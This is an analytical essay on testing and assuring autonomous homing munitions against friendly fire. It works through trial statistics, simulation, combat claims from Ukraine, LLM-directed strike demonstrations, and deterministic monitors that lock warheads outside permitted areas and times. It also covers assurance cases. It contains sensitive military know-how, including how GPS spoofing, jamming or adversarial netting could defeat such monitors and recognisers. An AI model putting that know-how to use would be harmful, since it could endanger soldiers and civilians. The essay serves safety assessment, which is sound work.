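Testing the 1-in-95,000 claim would be slightly absurd, since testers would have to fly about 28 trials for every munition the army means to fire. But they can run a trial without using up a munition by carrying the seeker under an aircraft, letting the software run and recording which vehicle it would have attacked. This leaves out the final steering, but it makes a few thousand trials look feasible. Three million would still be infeasible, because with a 20-minute search in each they would take about 114 years of flying.

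Even 2,995 trials without a failure support only a claim about the average across vehicle types. If testers divide them equally among ten types, each type gets about 300, enough to show only that the failure rate for ambulances, for example, is below about 1 per cent. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent for every type separately would take about 30,000 trials.

A munition also has a good chance of passing only if its true failure rate is far below the claimed rate. One with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the danger-close figure, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

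### When a trial fails

With one failure in *n* trials, testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure to that of none, and the upper limit satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05.

One failure raises the number of trials needed by a little under 60 per cent, and a second would raise it to about 6,300 for the 0.1 per cent claim. Testers can still support the claim after a failure, provided that they leave the munition unchanged and had decided beforehand how many trials to run.

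The second condition is easy to break. Suppose a programme plans 299 trials, has one failure and extends the series to 473. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance that the munition passes either the original series or the extended one is about 7.6 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. A programme that extends its tests after every failure will eventually pass some munitions that it should have rejected.

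However, engineers will rarely leave the munition unchanged after a failure. If it attacks a friendly ambulance in a trial, they will want to retrain the recogniser, and the results so far will then apply to software that nobody intends to use.

### How the assumptions fail

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test results predict a program's reliability in operation only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive there. They add that nobody then knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. They were writing about conventional software, but the warning seems to apply at least as strongly to machine learning, since some recognisers lost most of their accuracy in new scenes.

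Suppose the trials cover 95 per cent of the situations in which the munition will meet own vehicles, and it attacks the vehicles in 0.1 per cent of those situations. In the untested 5 per cent, it attacks them 10 per cent of the time. The overall rate is then about 0.6 per cent, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the untested situations. Another 10,000 trials in the situations already covered would not reveal this.

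Independent trials are just as hard to get. If testers make 30 passes over each of 100 vehicles, they have 3,000 results, but the recogniser may classify each vehicle the same way on every pass. They then effectively have 100 trials, and the upper limit is about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Munitions that fly together can fail together. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes the Russian V2U attack drone, whose wing colour corresponds to its place in the queue. A red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue, and its followers may go with it. A test flight of ten such drones is therefore closer to one independent trial than to ten.

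The software also has to stay unchanged, which conflicts with the way armies now buy it. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme aims to deliver "validated swarm packages" of aircraft, software and tactics that are ready to go to units in 90 days or less, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. To fit 2,995 trials into 90 days, testers would need to fly about 33 every day without changing anything. Each swarm is also meant to combine control and autonomy software from several suppliers, so an update from any one of them would change the tested system.

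Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The strict response is to start counting tests again from zero after each change. A less demanding one is to run the new version on every image stored from earlier flights and look for changed decisions. This would catch many bad fixes, but it covers only the situations in the archive, and it provides much weaker evidence if the developers trained the new version on the same images.

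The bound also doesn't allow for an enemy who adapts. Suppose one pattern of netting in 10,000 makes the recogniser fail. A set of 2,995 trials, each using a random pattern, has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. An enemy who finds that pattern can use it every day. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as opponents improve their evasion. An army therefore can't satisfy both of the last two assumptions for long, because the enemy catches up with frozen software and any update makes the trial count out of date.

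### The limits that researchers found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of what testing can't establish. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, roughly the level expected of flight controls. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

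Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models use a program's past failures and fixes to predict how reliable it will be after the next fix. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to under 0.0008. Extrapolating that trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion level, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

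Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

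Butler and Finelli also challenge the use of separately written versions of a program to check one another. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and they argue that experiments can't establish that independence at very low failure rates. The same objection applies to a munition that attacks only when two different recognisers agree. Testers can't simply multiply the two error rates to find how often both would mislabel a friendly vehicle, though they can measure it directly.

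Neither paper rules out testing a homing munition to the danger-close figure of one in a thousand per attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled nearly two decades later that the work was prompted by requirements of less than one failure in a billion, per hour or per cycle, which are far more demanding. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that anyone can claim only relatively modest levels with scientific justification, and one in a thousand is modest by the standards of this literature.

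The fuze figure is much harder to support with trials, and a recogniser has no equivalent of a fuze's independent safeguards. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

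### Counting evidence from before the trials

The bound ignores anything known about the munition before the first flight. In practice, its assessors have design reviews, laboratory results and perhaps the record of an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the trial results, but it normally requires a prior, which is a full description of how probable the assessors consider every possible failure rate. They rarely have enough evidence to specify a prior in that much detail, and the result can depend on those details.

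A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires assessors to commit to only one statement about the failure rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior compatible with that statement.

Suppose they are 80 per cent sure, before any trials, that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. They want to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80 per cent exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 20 per cent just above one in 1,000, where a bad munition is hardest to catch. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the munition meets the claim is at least

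0.8 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.8 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.999^*n*).

This reaches 95 per cent after about 1,730 trials, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary bound. If the assessors start out 90 per cent sure, they need about 830. If they are only 50 per cent sure, they need about 3,270, so weak prior evidence saves nothing. (Unlike statistical confidence, this 95 per cent is a probability that the claim is true, given the prior.)

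The prior evidence has to support something stricter than the claim if clean trials are to strengthen the case. If the assessors can say only that they are 80 per cent sure the rate is at most one in 1,000, the least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability just below that rate and 20 per cent just above it. Clean trials are almost equally likely at both rates, so the guaranteed probability that the claim is true stays at 80 per cent however many trials the testers run.

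For a homing munition, the hard part is justifying the 80 per cent. The Air Force recogniser's confidence of about 90 per cent would have been a very poor starting point. A better one might be an earlier version's record with the same sensor and vehicles, if the developers could show that their changes didn't affect how the munition treats friendly vehicles. Conservative Bayesian inference protects assessors against details they left out of their prior, but not against an error in the statement they put in.

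### What simulation multiplies

Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their pessimism about testing. Testers can demonstrate even very high reliability in a reasonable time if the system seldom receives an input when in use and each input can be tested very quickly. In their example, the system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, so testing takes about 16 days. They considered this exception of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

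A homing munition might seem to qualify if a whole engagement counts as one input. At a tenth of a second each, three million simulated engagements would take about three and a half days. Simulation also removes a difficulty that Butler and Finelli warn about, working out whether each answer was correct. We know which truck is friendly because the simulator placed it in the scene.

Simulation allows many more runs of the software, but it doesn't add to what the developers know about the world. If they modelled 12 friendly vehicles, three million runs show only how the recogniser treats those 12 models from many angles. The runs won't include a cage that a crew welded onto its vehicle last week unless somebody thought to model it. A recogniser could even score well in simulation by judging vehicles from the ground they stand on, as some radar networks did with real images.

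Testers can check the simulator by flying real trials and simulating each one as closely as possible. A real attack on own troops then requires either that the simulation also produced one or that it wrongly showed the munition leaving them alone. So

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulation misses a real attack.

Three million clean simulated runs make the first term tiny. But if testers have matched 299 real flights with simulations and found no missed attacks, they can show only that the second term is below about 1 per cent. The total is therefore also below about 1 per cent, a claim that 299 clean flights would have supported without any simulation.

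Engineers can do better by checking the simulator one part at a time. One flight produces thousands of images, and they can compare each with its simulated counterpart. They then need to show that the remaining differences are too small to change the label a recogniser assigns, which is difficult for recognisers whose labels sometimes change after a tiny change in the input.

Simulation is much more useful for finding failures. Testers can search millions of combinations of netting, light and angle for those where the recogniser classifies a friendly vehicle as hostile, then fly real trials in those conditions. A failure that recurs in flight is solid evidence against the munition, even if the simulator is flawed. The simple formula doesn't apply to these flights, because they are deliberately harder than ordinary use. But passing them still gives nearby soldiers better reason for confidence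 than passing the same number of easy flights.

### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

Combat tests weapons under real conditions, and more often than any test range can. Auterion, an American drone software company, claims that drones using its technology have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. The figure comes from the vendor's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, as reported by Bloomberg and relayed by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet. Neither Auterion nor RTVI says how many of the strikes took place near Ukrainian troops.

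Suppose none of the 6,000 strikes hit own troops, although nobody has reported such a record. If own troops had been in reach every time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/6,000, or 0.05 per cent, which is below the danger-close line. If they were in reach in only 5 per cent of strikes, there were 300 exposures and the limit is 1 per cent. An army that kept using the drones in exactly the same way could still claim fewer than one attack on own troops per 2,000 strikes. But that figure is low mainly because own troops were usually out of reach, so it does not show that a crew in reach is safe.

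The claim also depends on somebody noticing each mistake. A drone destroys itself when it attacks, and a unit that loses a truck near the front may well blame the enemy. If investigators recognised only half of all attacks on own troops, the limit would double to 2 per cent.

"Autonomous strike" also covers more than one thing. In a demonstration that Bloomberg attended at a farm in Maryland, an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned a section of it to each of five small drones, which flew there by themselves and hit its side with chalk charges. This shows only that the drones can hold a target that a person has chosen. Meier says that drones with newer hardware have carried out only hundreds of strikes with automatic recognition, and that a person has to confirm any target the AI chooses. If there were 500 such strikes, with own troops in reach in 5 per cent of them,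 there would be 25 exposures and an upper limit of about 11 per cent. Even that limit would apply to the recogniser and the operator together.

Operators' decisions to confirm or reject targets could be better evidence than a count of completed strikes, which omits the rejected targets. Each time an operator rejects a target because it is a friendly vehicle, the recogniser has made an error that could have killed friendly troops, but nobody has been hurt. If Auterion or the Ukrainian army logged every target the recogniser nominated and what it later turned out to be, they could estimate the recogniser's own error rate in combat.

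It also leaves out flights that never ended in a strike. Auterion has shipped more than 30,000 of its strike kits to Ukraine, about five for every strike it claims. Many of the other kits may still be in storage, and some may have failed because of jamming or ordinary faults. The two figures may also refer to different dates, so the ratio isn't a success rate, but it shows how little is public about the number of flights attempted.

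Even a large number of flights is weak evidence of safety near own troops if few of the flights came near them. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres and an optical system for detecting, tracking and attacking targets autonomously. Presumably few Ukrainian soldiers were near those targets. If ten of the 10,000 flights came near Ukrainian soldiers and none attacked them, that record would show only that the risk per exposure was below about 26 per cent.

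### Weapons directed by large general models

All of this is easiest to apply to a small, fixed recogniser that sorts images into a list of classes. The ALMA drone is close to that, and it also relied on a map drawn by people, according to the headline of TechRadar's report. However, some developers are now giving much larger models a role in the attack.

*AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) describes a demonstration in central California of a system made by Scout AI, an American start-up. After a person typed a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) planned the mission and assigned parts of it to models with around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. Those models issued their own commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint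 and released the drones, and one of them found a truck and blew it up, without a person intervening along the way. Scout AI (2026) says it filmed the demonstration on real hardware, without scripted control.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs quotes from a WIRED report, thinks the United States needs to use such AI to stay competitive. But he doubts how well anyone can verify that these models behave reliably and securely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in 2026 that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The statement carries some weight because a developer has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do, but it is a judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

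The size of the model doesn't change the zero-failure bound. After 2,995 independent trials without an attack on own troops, testers can make the 0.1 per cent claim whether the system has a few million parameters or a hundred billion. Deciding what the trials should cover is the difficult part. For a fixed recogniser, testers vary the vehicle, the light, the angle and the ground. For Scout AI's system they would also have to vary the wording of the order, the plan that the large model makes from it and the instructions it passes to the smaller models. "Clear the road to the bridge" and "destroy the vehicles on the bridge road" might produce different plans, only one of which puts a friendly truck on the target list.

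One advantage of general models is that a model that can read text might hold fire on a tank after receiving a radio report that friendly troops have captured it. But radio reports would then be inputs too, so testers would have to include late, garbled and false ones.

Anthropic and the company Andon Labs have built evaluations in which AI models fly a drone to locate something and follow it. These are a sensible measure of whether a model can control a drone. A test of safety near friendly troops would also need a nearly identical second object that the drone must leave alone, and it would have to repeat the choice thousands of times with the same version of the model. Scout AI estimates that its system needs at least another year of development before deployment, so trials of the version in the video would provide little evidence about the one that soldiers eventually get.

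## Limits that do not depend on recognition

Testers need thousands of trials only if own troops' safety depends on the recogniser. Engineers can instead assume that the recogniser always fails, as the army's fuze reviewers do with software, and restrict where and when the munition can attack. If those restrictions work, troops outside the permitted area or time are safe however bad the recogniser is.

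The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) introduces the term "deterministic checkpoint" for restrictions of this kind. At a checkpoint, a person or a simple program reviews what the complex software is about to do and can step in. "Deterministic" means the same inputs always produce the same output. In one example, from a standard for uncrewed aircraft, a monitor watches a complicated function and hands control to a simple recovery routine if the function exceeds its bounds.

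When a munition's recogniser proposes an attack, the monitor compares the munition's position and clock with the permitted area and hours, and locks the warhead if either is outside them. The monitor only has to compare a few numbers, whereas the recogniser has to interpret an image with perhaps a million pixels. Testers can therefore run the monitor through millions of simulated positions on both sides of a boundary, which work as well as real ones for this purpose. They still have to show that the navigation system supplies the right position, and the launching team has to draw the boundary in the right place.

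### Moving the burden of proof

For one friendly vehicle and one flight, let *b* be the probability that the munition attacks outside its permitted area, *e* the probability that the vehicle is inside the area during the search, and *m* the probability that the munition attacks the vehicle if it is inside. Then

risk ≤ *b* + *e* × *m*.

In the worst case for recognition, *m* is 1. If the boundary fails in one flight in 10,000 and the vehicle strays inside it in one flight in 200, the risk is at most 0.51 per cent, about five times the danger-close figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the vehicle straying inside, so a better boundary mechanism would hardly reduce it.

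If testers can show that *m* is at most 10 per cent, the risk falls to 0.06 per cent, which is below the danger-close line. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they need 29 trials without a failure, compared with 2,995 for a recogniser that has to meet the 0.1 per cent figure alone. The recogniser still needs testing, but the limits make a modest result sufficient. The 29 trials would have to use the vehicles most likely to stray, such as a muddy ambulance on the wrong road. The army would also need records of how often its units get lost to justify the figure of one in 200.

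### Arming distance

The fuze's arming distance protects the launching team during the first seconds of flight. The US Department of Defense wants the AI to be unable to control arming or bypass the arming safety features. It also advises that firing should require at least two independent messages in the right order.

The arming distance gives no protection to soldiers further along the route. It may not even protect the launching team for the whole flight, because many fuzes measure distance by elapsed time or by how far the munition has travelled. That works for a shell, which keeps moving away from the gun. But a loitering munition that flies a circle 200 metres across, starting from its launcher, has travelled about 600 metres after one lap and is back above the team.

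Engineers could add a condition that keeps the fuze safe until the munition has entered its search area. This condition depends on navigation, so it should not replace the ordinary arming distance.

### Homing torpedoes in the Second World War

In the 1940s, navies faced the problem of a weapon that could turn back toward the vessel that launched it. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of American torpedoes, describes the main new safety requirement for homing torpedoes: they must not home on the launching vessel or other friendly vessels.

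The American Mk 24, nicknamed Fido, was a torpedo that aircraft dropped against submerged submarines. Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its body picked up propeller noise, and it steered towards the louder side. It could not distinguish friendly propellers from enemy ones, so its designers limited how close to the surface it could home. If it rose above about 40 feet (12 metres), its depth control took over from the homing system and kept it below most ships' hulls. This limit relied on a pressure gauge, which engineers could test in a tank.

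The Mk 27, which submarines fired at escort ships, had the opposite limit, a "floor" switch that stopped it from homing on the launching submarine below it. Some torpedoes also ran straight towards the target area before they began to home, and some had a device to prevent circular runs.

The Naval Submarine League credits the Mk 24 with sinking 37 submarines and the Mk 27 with 33 hits from 106 shots. However, the Mk 24's ceiling also prevented it from attacking a submarine on the surface. Allied aircraft didn't drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships hunting submarines, which suggests that the Allies didn't rely on the depth switch alone. There were still incidents, including one in which a torpedo chased the British carrier HMS Biter.

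According to NavWeaps, the German T5 torpedo homed on noise at around 24.5 kilohertz, which matched the propellers of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots. Wreck Diving Magazine (2009) reports that U-boat command twice told captains to dive deep after firing one, in case it came back. The magazine also relays a hint from a Mr Coppock that his office knew of five U-boats hit by their own torpedoes, but this is second-hand and should count only as a suspicion. The order to dive deep made the crew responsible for getting out of the torpedo's reach, which they might not have been able to do with an escort close by.

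Depth was a convenient limit at sea because the target and the friendly ships were usually at different depths. On land, friendly and enemy vehicles drive on the same surface, so the launching team has to separate them by map position and time.

### Area limits and position errors

An area limit protects troops outside the boundary only if the munition can determine its own position accurately. Suppose its position error in the direction of own troops follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 metres. A margin of about 186 metres would then be too small in one flight in 10,000. The margin also has to cover the 60 metres that a munition flying at 30 metres a second travels in the 2 seconds it might take to turn away, and the reach of the blast, say another 100 metres. The boundary would therefore have to be roughly 350 metres from the nearest own troops.

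On the same bell curve, another 52 metres of margin would cut the one in 10,000 chance to one in a million. But large navigation errors tend to have separate causes, such as a wrong grid reference or an enemy transmitter. *Risks and Control Measures*, a literature review on autonomous weapons by Maathuis and Cools, lists threats to uncrewed aircraft that include jamming, false commands and GPS spoofing, which feeds a receiver false satellite signals. If spoofing shifts the munition's calculated position by 2 kilometres, a 350-metre margin won't help. The munition could compare its satellite position with one from its own motion sensors and disarm when they disagree, although a slow enough shift might pass that check.

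The boundary can also fail if the target's position is estimated wrongly. A munition inside the area can detect a vehicle outside it, so the monitor has to check the target's position as well. If the munition estimates distance from the target's label, as Scaleout's single-camera drone does, a wrong label can place an outside vehicle inside the boundary, and the limit then depends on the recogniser. It is safer for the monitor to stop the attack when the munition's own position crosses the boundary, whatever the recogniser has estimated about the target.

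These limits do not protect friendly troops if the launching team is wrong about which side of the boundary they are on. If an allied patrol's last position report is an hour old, the munition can stay within its boundary and still attack the patrol.

### Time limits and self-destruction

A limit on search time reduces the chance that someone enters the area during the search. Suppose friendly vehicles enter a search area at random, on average once every 10 hours. The chance that at least one enters is about 3.3 per cent during a 20-minute search and about 0.17 per cent during a one-minute search. The time limit doesn't protect a vehicle that was already there at launch.

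The timer should end the search at a set clock time, not only after a set length of flight. If neighbouring units have agreed to stay out of the area from 06:00 to 06:20 and the launch is five minutes late, a 20-minute timer will let the munition search until 06:25.

A munition that has found no target by then can explode, disarm itself and fall, or fly to a place its operator has chosen. The US Department of Defense advises planning such places, including zones for self-destruction, before the mission and avoiding methods that leave unexploded ordnance. An explosion over the search area is harmless to own troops only if they have stayed out of it. Disarming avoids the explosion, but soldiers who find the munition later can't see whether it has disarmed. If 1,000 munitions try to disarm themselves and 1 per cent fail, ten live warheads will be lying on ground that the army may soon occupy.

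### Brimstone's search limits and its laser

Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, combined several of these limits. The Royal Air Force wanted it to attack massed Soviet armour, and its 1992 requirement called for a completely autonomous weapon, according to Think Defence. The missile entered service in March 2005 with a short-wavelength radar seeker that could distinguish tanks from trucks.

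A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the values for each shot: a target position, the distances at which to start searching, stop searching and self-destruct, and an attack mode. If own troops were 7 kilometres along the missile's path and enemy tanks were at 12, the crew could set the search to start at 10 kilometres and stop at 13, with self-destruction at 14. The missile would then pass over its own side before its seeker began searching. Airforce Technology says search areas are assigned "to minimise the risk to friendly forces".

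The restriction to armoured vehicles was a weaker protection because it depended on recognition, and it did nothing to protect friendly tank crews. In trials in California in October 2005, 30 of 31 Brimstone shots hit, and the targets included American-designed M60 tanks as well as Soviet-designed T-72s. This is good evidence that the missile could hit armour, but Think Defence's account mentions no vehicles it was supposed to leave alone. A limit to one class of target works without recognition only if something physical enforces it, as depth did for the Mk 24.

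In Afghanistan, the main problem was that civilians and insurgents used the same roads and similar vehicles, which an area limit couldn't solve. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus and a pickup truck full of fighters looked much alike on Brimstone's radar. FlightGlobal describes the radar-only seeker as incompatible with the rules of engagement, which required a person to watch until impact.

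Britain therefore ordered an urgent modification in 2007. The new version entered service in December 2008 with an added seeker that homes on laser light reflected from the target, so a person could choose the vehicle by keeping a laser on it. Development cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile. With laser guidance, the missile no longer selects its own target, but a person can still point the laser at the wrong vehicle, and smoke or dust can block the beam.

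Britain kept the autonomous mode. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once, alongside two laser-guided modes. In September 2011 a single Brimstone salvo destroyed eight vehicles in a large concentration of Libyan government armour near Sebha, an attack much closer to the kind of battle its designers had planned for.

### Beacons and other friend identification

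Own troops can also identify themselves with a panel, an infrared marker or a transponder that replies to a coded radio signal. Of the limits in this section, only this one could save own troops crewing a captured enemy tank inside the search area, and only if the tank carries such a device and the munition can read it.

A valid reply is good evidence that a vehicle is friendly, but a friendly vehicle may fail to reply, as happened with the Tornado aircraft shot down in 2003. Suppose that 80 per cent of own vehicles carry a beacon and that 95 per cent of the beacons work. About 24 per cent of the vehicles are then unprotected, so the beacons cut the average risk roughly fourfold. If every vehicle carried one, the cut would be twentyfold. The unprotected vehicles are likely to include those of allies with different equipment and those whose electrics have been damaged in the fighting. A jammer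 could also silence every beacon in the area at once.

Beacons can also endanger the people who carry them. An infrared marker is visible to an enemy with the right camera, and a transponder that transmits continuously reveals its position to anyone with a suitable receiver. A transponder that stays silent until it receives a valid coded signal is safer, but the munition must then carry the codes. The enemy may recover them from a munition that fails to explode, and could use them to trigger own troops' transponders or imitate their replies.

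### Stop commands and lost links

Soldiers in the Picatinny surveys asked for a way to stop the weapon. The US Department of Defense advises giving the operator an abort function that is separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that one fault can't disable both. The operator should also be able to stop an individual munition that does not respond to a command sent to its whole group. The department's general requirement for an operator's abort applies only "if appropriate and feasible".

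A command to abort can arrive too late even when the link works. Suppose a munition begins its dive 300 metres from a friendly ambulance and flies at 30 metres a second, so that it hits after 10 seconds. A soldier needs 3 seconds to realise what it is diving at and 5 seconds to reach the operator by radio. The operator needs 2 seconds to react, and the command takes 1 second to reach the munition. That adds up to 11 seconds, so the command arrives one second after impact.

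If the link fails, a stop command can't reach the munition, which can still attack. Designers can instead require the operator to keep renewing a permission signal, so that the munition stops when the signal does. The department similarly wants a system to enter a safe state after losing its link for a set time. This protects own troops, but it also lets an enemy with a jammer stop every attack, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for buying an autonomous munition.

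### A Ukrainian trial with almost no other limits

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a trial in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said that ten quadcopters went to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 and switched to an AI "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection or video and that "Everything it sees will be killed".

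Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the trial, and Ukraine officially prohibits AI control of the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in drones that work. The deaths were inferred from what human-piloted drones found afterwards, which he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If each hit used up one drone, about seven of the ten found nothing, missed or failed, and it is unclear where they ended up.

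If his account is accurate, Ukrainian soldiers' safety depended on the boundary and on nobody straying across it. In the formula above, *m* was close to 1 by design, since the drones were meant to attack whatever they found. Without a link, no operator could stop them, and the accounts mention no beacons. UNIAN, relaying a report by Ars Technica, writes that such an attack requires careful planning and risks friendly fire.

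dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about 10 minutes before they began to search. The risk to their own side depends heavily on whether elapsed time or measured position triggered the search. A drone that starts searching after 10 minutes would be 1.2 kilometres short if it had flown into a headwind of 2 metres a second without correcting for it, and might be over its own side's trenches. A drone that checks its position would avoid this error, but jamming near the front might leave it without a satellite fix.

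No report of the trial mentions Ukrainian casualties, but a single operation shows little about how often the boundary would fail. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If one had hit a Ukrainian position, the strike might therefore have been hard to tell from a Russian attack.

### What tighter limits cost

The limits that protect own troops also protect any enemy who stays close to those troops. With a 350-metre margin, the munition can't attack an enemy position 100 metres from a friendly platoon, although the platoon may need it most against an enemy that close.

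The safety margin restricts the weapon even more when the target is moving. Suppose an observer last saw an enemy tank five minutes ago, it can move at 20 kilometres an hour, and own troops are 1 kilometre from where he saw it. The tank may now be anywhere within about 1.7 kilometres of that point. To keep the margin, a circular search area centred there can have a radius of at most 650 metres, which covers about 15 per cent of the ground where the tank could be. The commander can accept a probable miss, enlarge the search area and put the troops at risk, or pull the troops back and give up ground.

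If the report is only one minute old, however, the tank can have moved only about 330 metres and is still inside the small area. Better reconnaissance therefore greatly reduces the disadvantage of a tight limit. But if somebody can watch the tank that closely, the team may not need a munition that chooses its own target.

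## Assurance cases and official approval

Whoever approves a homing munition has to combine several kinds of evidence, such as navigation trials and records of how often units get lost. An assurance case is a written argument linking such evidence to a claim such as "safe enough in this use". *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) uses a common definition in which a safety case covers "a given application in a given operating environment". A munition therefore needs a separate argument for each kind of use.

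Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for assurance cases for Dstl. Their method uses claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The case should label any unjustified claim as an assumption.

### A small case for use within 500 metres

Take the claim "this munition may be used within 500 metres of own troops in this setting". Bloomfield and colleagues warn that top-level claims are usually too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so the first job is to make this one precise:

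- "This munition" means one type of airframe with one version of its software.
- "Within 500 metres" means that the edge of the search area is 350 to 500 metres from the nearest known own troops. The lower figure is the margin worked out earlier for navigation error, turning and blast.
- "This setting" means open farmland, in daylight and without snow, with a search of at most 20 minutes and neighbouring units warned of the area and times.
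- "May be used" means that the risk to any one own vehicle is at most 0.1 per cent per flight, the danger-close figure.

The last of these is a choice that the York guidance leaves open. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". They add that people may tolerate a different risk from an autonomous system than from an ordinary one, so a direct comparison may not settle the matter. The accepted risk from artillery may therefore not be enough to set the limit for homing munitions.

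The argument can then use the earlier formula for munitions with a boundary, risk ≤ *b* + *e* × *m*. With the same invented figures, the risk is at most 0.06 per cent. Each of the three figures becomes a sub-claim, and a fourth sub-claim covers what happens when the setting changes.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | What would suspend approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition attacks outside its area in at most 1 flight in 10,000 (*b*) | Simulated runs of the monitor, navigation errors measured in flight, jamming trials | The enemy sends false satellite signals, or the team enters the wrong grid reference | A munition crosses the boundary without disarming |
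| A given own vehicle is inside the area in at most 1 flight in 200 (*e*) | Position records from exercises | Units get lost more often in battle, and allies are missing from the records | Three strays in the first 100 flights |
| The munition attacks at most 10% of own vehicles that stray inside (*m*) | 29 trials without a failure, using the vehicles most likely to stray | The trial vehicles were cleaner than real ones, or none was a captured tank | A new version of the recogniser, or a new type of own vehicle |
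| Teams launch only in this setting, and the munition disarms if conditions change | Drills with launching teams, flights into fog and snow | Fog forms during the search and nothing on board detects it | A launch outside the setting |

The fourth row follows the York guidance, which divides the top-level claim in two. The system must be safe inside its defined operating context and remain safe when it leaves that context, whether or not the exit was planned.

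A case also needs what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim, which explains why the sub-claims are together enough. Here the side claim is that the formula covers every way the munition could hit a friendly vehicle. The formula doesn't cover a fuze that arms too early beside the launching team, so that hazard needs a separate argument.

Statistical confidence also weakens when claims are combined. If testers support each of the three figures at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that they have accepted at least one bad figure can be as high as 15 per cent. To keep that total chance to 5 per cent, they could allow about a 1.7 per cent chance of error for each figure, which would raise the number of recognition trials from 29 to 39.

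### Doubts that could defeat the case

The Adelard templates use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. If the munition attacked a muddy ambulance in 12 of the 29 trials, that would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it is evidence that the sub-claim is false. If all 29 trials went well but a photograph showed that somebody had washed the ambulances every morning, that would be an *undercutting* defeater. The munition might still recognise a muddy ambulance, but the trials would no longer be evidence that it does.

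Engineers can address the problem raised by the photograph by repeating the trials with dirty vehicles. More trials can't resolve the problem of a captured tank with a friendly crew, so the assurance case needs another condition, such as a check before each launch that no unit nearby is driving captured vehicles. The case also needs evidence that this check works.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. They held two workshops to look for defeaters, with people from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl and elsewhere. An ambulance driver would be a good person to invite to a workshop on this munition.

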